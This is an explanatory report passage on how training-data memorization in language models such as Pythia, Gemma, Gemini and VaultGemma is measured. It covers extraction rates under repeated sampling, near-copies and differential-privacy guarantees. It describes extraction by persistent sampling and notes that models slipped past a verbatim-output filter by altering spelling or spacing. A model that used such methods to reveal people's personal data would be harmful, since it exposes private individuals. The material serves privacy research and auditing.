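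Hayes and colleagues also tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. Pythia 2.8B completed 1.3% of them with greedy decoding, but 9.04% were extractable with unlimited tries. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Even unlimited tries could not extract some emails, because each model sampled only from its 40 most probable tokens at each step and so could never produce a passage containing a less probable one. Lucky guesses explain few of the extra matches. The same test on emails that the model had not seen produced almost no matches until the number of tries passed 50,000.

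Greedy decoding can also overstate what an ordinary user would see. When an email counted as extracted only if it had at least an even chance of appearing, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 tries per email to reach the greedy rate of 1.3%. So the greedy rate may well be an upper bound for someone who asks once or twice, but it is too low for a persistent attacker.

Greedy decoding can even rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but with random sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate at every number of tries. Nothing suggests that the order of PaLM and PaLM 2 would also change under random sampling, but comparing their greedy rates can't rule it out.

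### Other prompts

The standard test also uses only one prompt per passage. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) proved in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that a model can output a passage in full when given some other prompt, even if no score based on how it continues the passage's own opening detects this. The 50-token test is such a score, so it can't be a strict upper bound on what can leak. The paper's example requires a developer who deliberately hides the text, so it is more a concern for outside auditors than a reason to doubt Google's results.

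Even a harmless addition to a prompt can lower the average extraction rate while raising the risk for particular passages. Satvaty and colleagues placed a retrieved document in front of 50,000 passages of web text, as many chatbots do when they look something up. The overall extraction rate fell, but many passages remained extractable, and some became extractable only with the added document.

Users can sometimes get deployed models to output training text, but *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that model family, found that the text was often boilerplate code or web content.

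### Near-copies

A near-copy can leak as much private data as an exact one. In the invented notice about the allotment society, Model B changed one word in ten and still gave Ruth Ellery's phone number. That is an edit distance of 10%, so it counts as approximate memorization. An output that got every word right except the phone number would also count. The approximate rate therefore includes leaks that the exact rate leaves out, but also some outputs that reveal nothing private.

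In Google's newer models, near-copies make up a much larger share of what the tests find. The Gemma Team found about 50% more near-copies than exact copies. *Gemini 2.5* reports 14 near-copies for every exact copy for Gemini 1.5, and Google DeepMind found about 24 for Gemma 3. However, for some of Gemma 2's data sources, Google DeepMind found no more near-copies than exact copies.

A rising ratio means that exact matches fell faster than near-copies. Going from 1.5 to 24 is a 16-fold rise, so if the rate of exact matches fell 100-fold between two such models, the rate of near-copies fell only about sixfold. Gemma 3 still has a lower rate than the earlier models when near-copies are included. But the later descriptions of the PaLM 2 comparison cover only exact matches, so near-copies might have fallen less than exact matches did.

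An exact-match rate can drop to zero without the model forgetting anything. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that stops a model from writing out strings of ten tokens from its training data. They describe it in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, which also compares two sizes of PaLM. Even without special prompting, the models they tested sometimes got past the filter by changing a spelling, a punctuation mark or some spacing and then continuing with the memorized text.

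In unfiltered GPT-Neo models, Ippolito and colleagues classed up to twice as many passages as memorized when they also counted near-copies. Their similarity score differs from Google's, and they warned that it may both overcount and undercount. A human reader might not call every match a copy.

### Does a match prove memorization?

Counting more kinds of match makes it more likely that predictable text will be counted as memorized. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* uses a comparison with unseen text to show how much that risk depends on the length of the match. The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B with 50-token prompts on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it.

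| Length of continuation | Passages from the training data | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction. At 50 tokens, the false-positive rate comes from a single match, and that passage was in fact in the training data. A 50-token match is therefore strong evidence of memorization, at least for text like Wikipedia. The false-positive rate could be higher for more formulaic text, such as software licences.

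A failure to match is much weaker evidence that the model has *not* memorized the passage. The same researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on books from its training data. They compared each book with one that the same author published after the training cutoff. In the newer book, they found the highest probability that the model gave to any 50-token passage, excluding quotations from older works. They counted text in the older book as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than that.

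By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 tries. Extracting the least probable memorized passages would take about $3\times10^{21}$ tries, which at a thousand tries per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. The standard test misses most of what a model has memorized, but much of what it misses would take too many tries to extract by repeated sampling. A famous novel is also an extreme case, because the web has many copies of it and quotations from it. The researchers found practically no memorization of another of the books, *Killer Instinct*.

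### Personal data in memorized text

The memorization rate counts a passage containing someone's home address the same as one containing only a software licence. Google has therefore also scanned the memorized outputs of its newer models for personal data, using a Google Cloud tool that looks for patterns such as names, email addresses and account numbers and sorts them into three levels of severity.

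- **Gemma:** no data at the highest level, but some at the lower two.
- **Gemma 2:** no data at the highest level, and a reported 0.00026% of memorized data at lower levels.
- **Gemma 3 and the Gemini 2 models, including Gemini 2.5:** no personal data at any level.

The tool ignores context, so it produces many false positives. For example, it can flag a company's public switchboard number as a private number. Google therefore says its figures are probably overestimates.

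That is true of the outputs it scanned, but the scans cover only sampled passages that the model reproduced. If a scan of 1,000 memorized outputs found no personal data, as many as 0.3% of all memorized outputs could still contain some. The tool probably also misses private facts in ordinary prose, such as a sentence about someone's illness, more often than it misses phone numbers.

The Gemma 2 figure of 0.00026% is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it means one in about 385,000 memorized outputs. Because the memorization rate was below 0.1%, Google would have had to test more than 380 million passages to expect one such output. The percentage may instead refer to all tested passages or to some other unit, but it is very low in any case.

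Filtering the training data can also reduce leaks of personal data without changing the overall memorization rate. Google filtered certain personal information out of the training data for the Gemma models, and a model can't memorize an address that isn't in its training data. Conversely, a model with a lower memorization rate than its predecessor can leak more private data if its training set contains more of it.

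### Training with differential privacy

All these tests might miss something that a different prompt, more tries or a different sample would reveal. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting how much any one example can change the model during training. At each step, the training program caps the influence of every example and adds random noise. The resulting limit holds for any prompt and any number of tries.

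Google used this method for VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the same data as the largest Gemma 2 model. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, reports that a test on about a million training passages detected no exact or approximate memorization. If the passages were a random sample, the true rate is probably below three in a million.

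The guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one such sequence, $A$ the training method and $S$ any set of possible results. Then

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta$$

For VaultGemma, $\varepsilon$ is at most 2 and $\delta$ is about one in ten billion. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, adding a sequence to the training data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as probable, apart from $\delta$. One such outcome is an attacker extracting a phone number from the model.

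How much protection this gives depends on how easy the secret was to guess in the first place. Che and colleagues worked out the exact limit. If an attacker who makes one guess would be right with probability $\kappa$ without the sequence, then with it (and ignoring $\delta$) the attacker succeeds with probability at most

$$\min\left(e^{\varepsilon}\kappa,\; 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\kappa)\right)$$

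For seven random digits, $\kappa$ is one in ten million, and the limit is still less than one in a million. For a work email address that follows the employer's usual pattern, $\kappa$ might be 20%, and the limit rises to 89%. This limit is a worst case over all possible training methods, not an estimate for VaultGemma, but the guarantee provides very little assurance for secrets this easy to guess.

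Repetition weakens the guarantee as well, because it treats each copy of a sequence as a separate example. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. The simplest way to allow for copies is to multiply $\varepsilon$ by their number. For the seven random digits, this gives:

| Copies in the training data | Highest possible chance of extraction |
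|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 2 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 450 |
| 7 | 1 in 8 |

The real chances are probably far lower, but the guarantee does not rule these out. According to *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the blog post that announced the model, if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally provide it. Someone whose phone number is on twenty web pages therefore gets little protection. Sinha and McKenna note that where data clearly belongs to particular users, it would be better to apply the guarantee to all of one user's data together.

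This protection also greatly reduces performance. *VaultGemma* compares the model's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 11%, while the Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40%.

In a 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on repeated text to look for memorization that Google's test might have missed. They used about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly and 12.7% within an edit distance of 10%. Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained without differential privacy, completed 10.9% exactly.

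These results are compatible with Google's, because a random sample contains few heavily repeated passages and the guarantee is weak for repeated text anyway. It is unclear how much of the 7.6% is memorization, because Diwan and colleagues did not test comparable unseen text. GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, completed about 6% of the heavily repeated passages that Carlini and colleagues took from it. The two samples differ, but the similar figures suggest that predictable text could account for much of VaultGemma's score. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B is also hard to interpret, because VaultGemma is smaller and generally worse at predicting text.

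Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 prompts that asked for contact details. They confirmed through web searches that two of the answers contained real people's information. They point out that this is not calibrated evidence of memorization, because they had no access to the training data.
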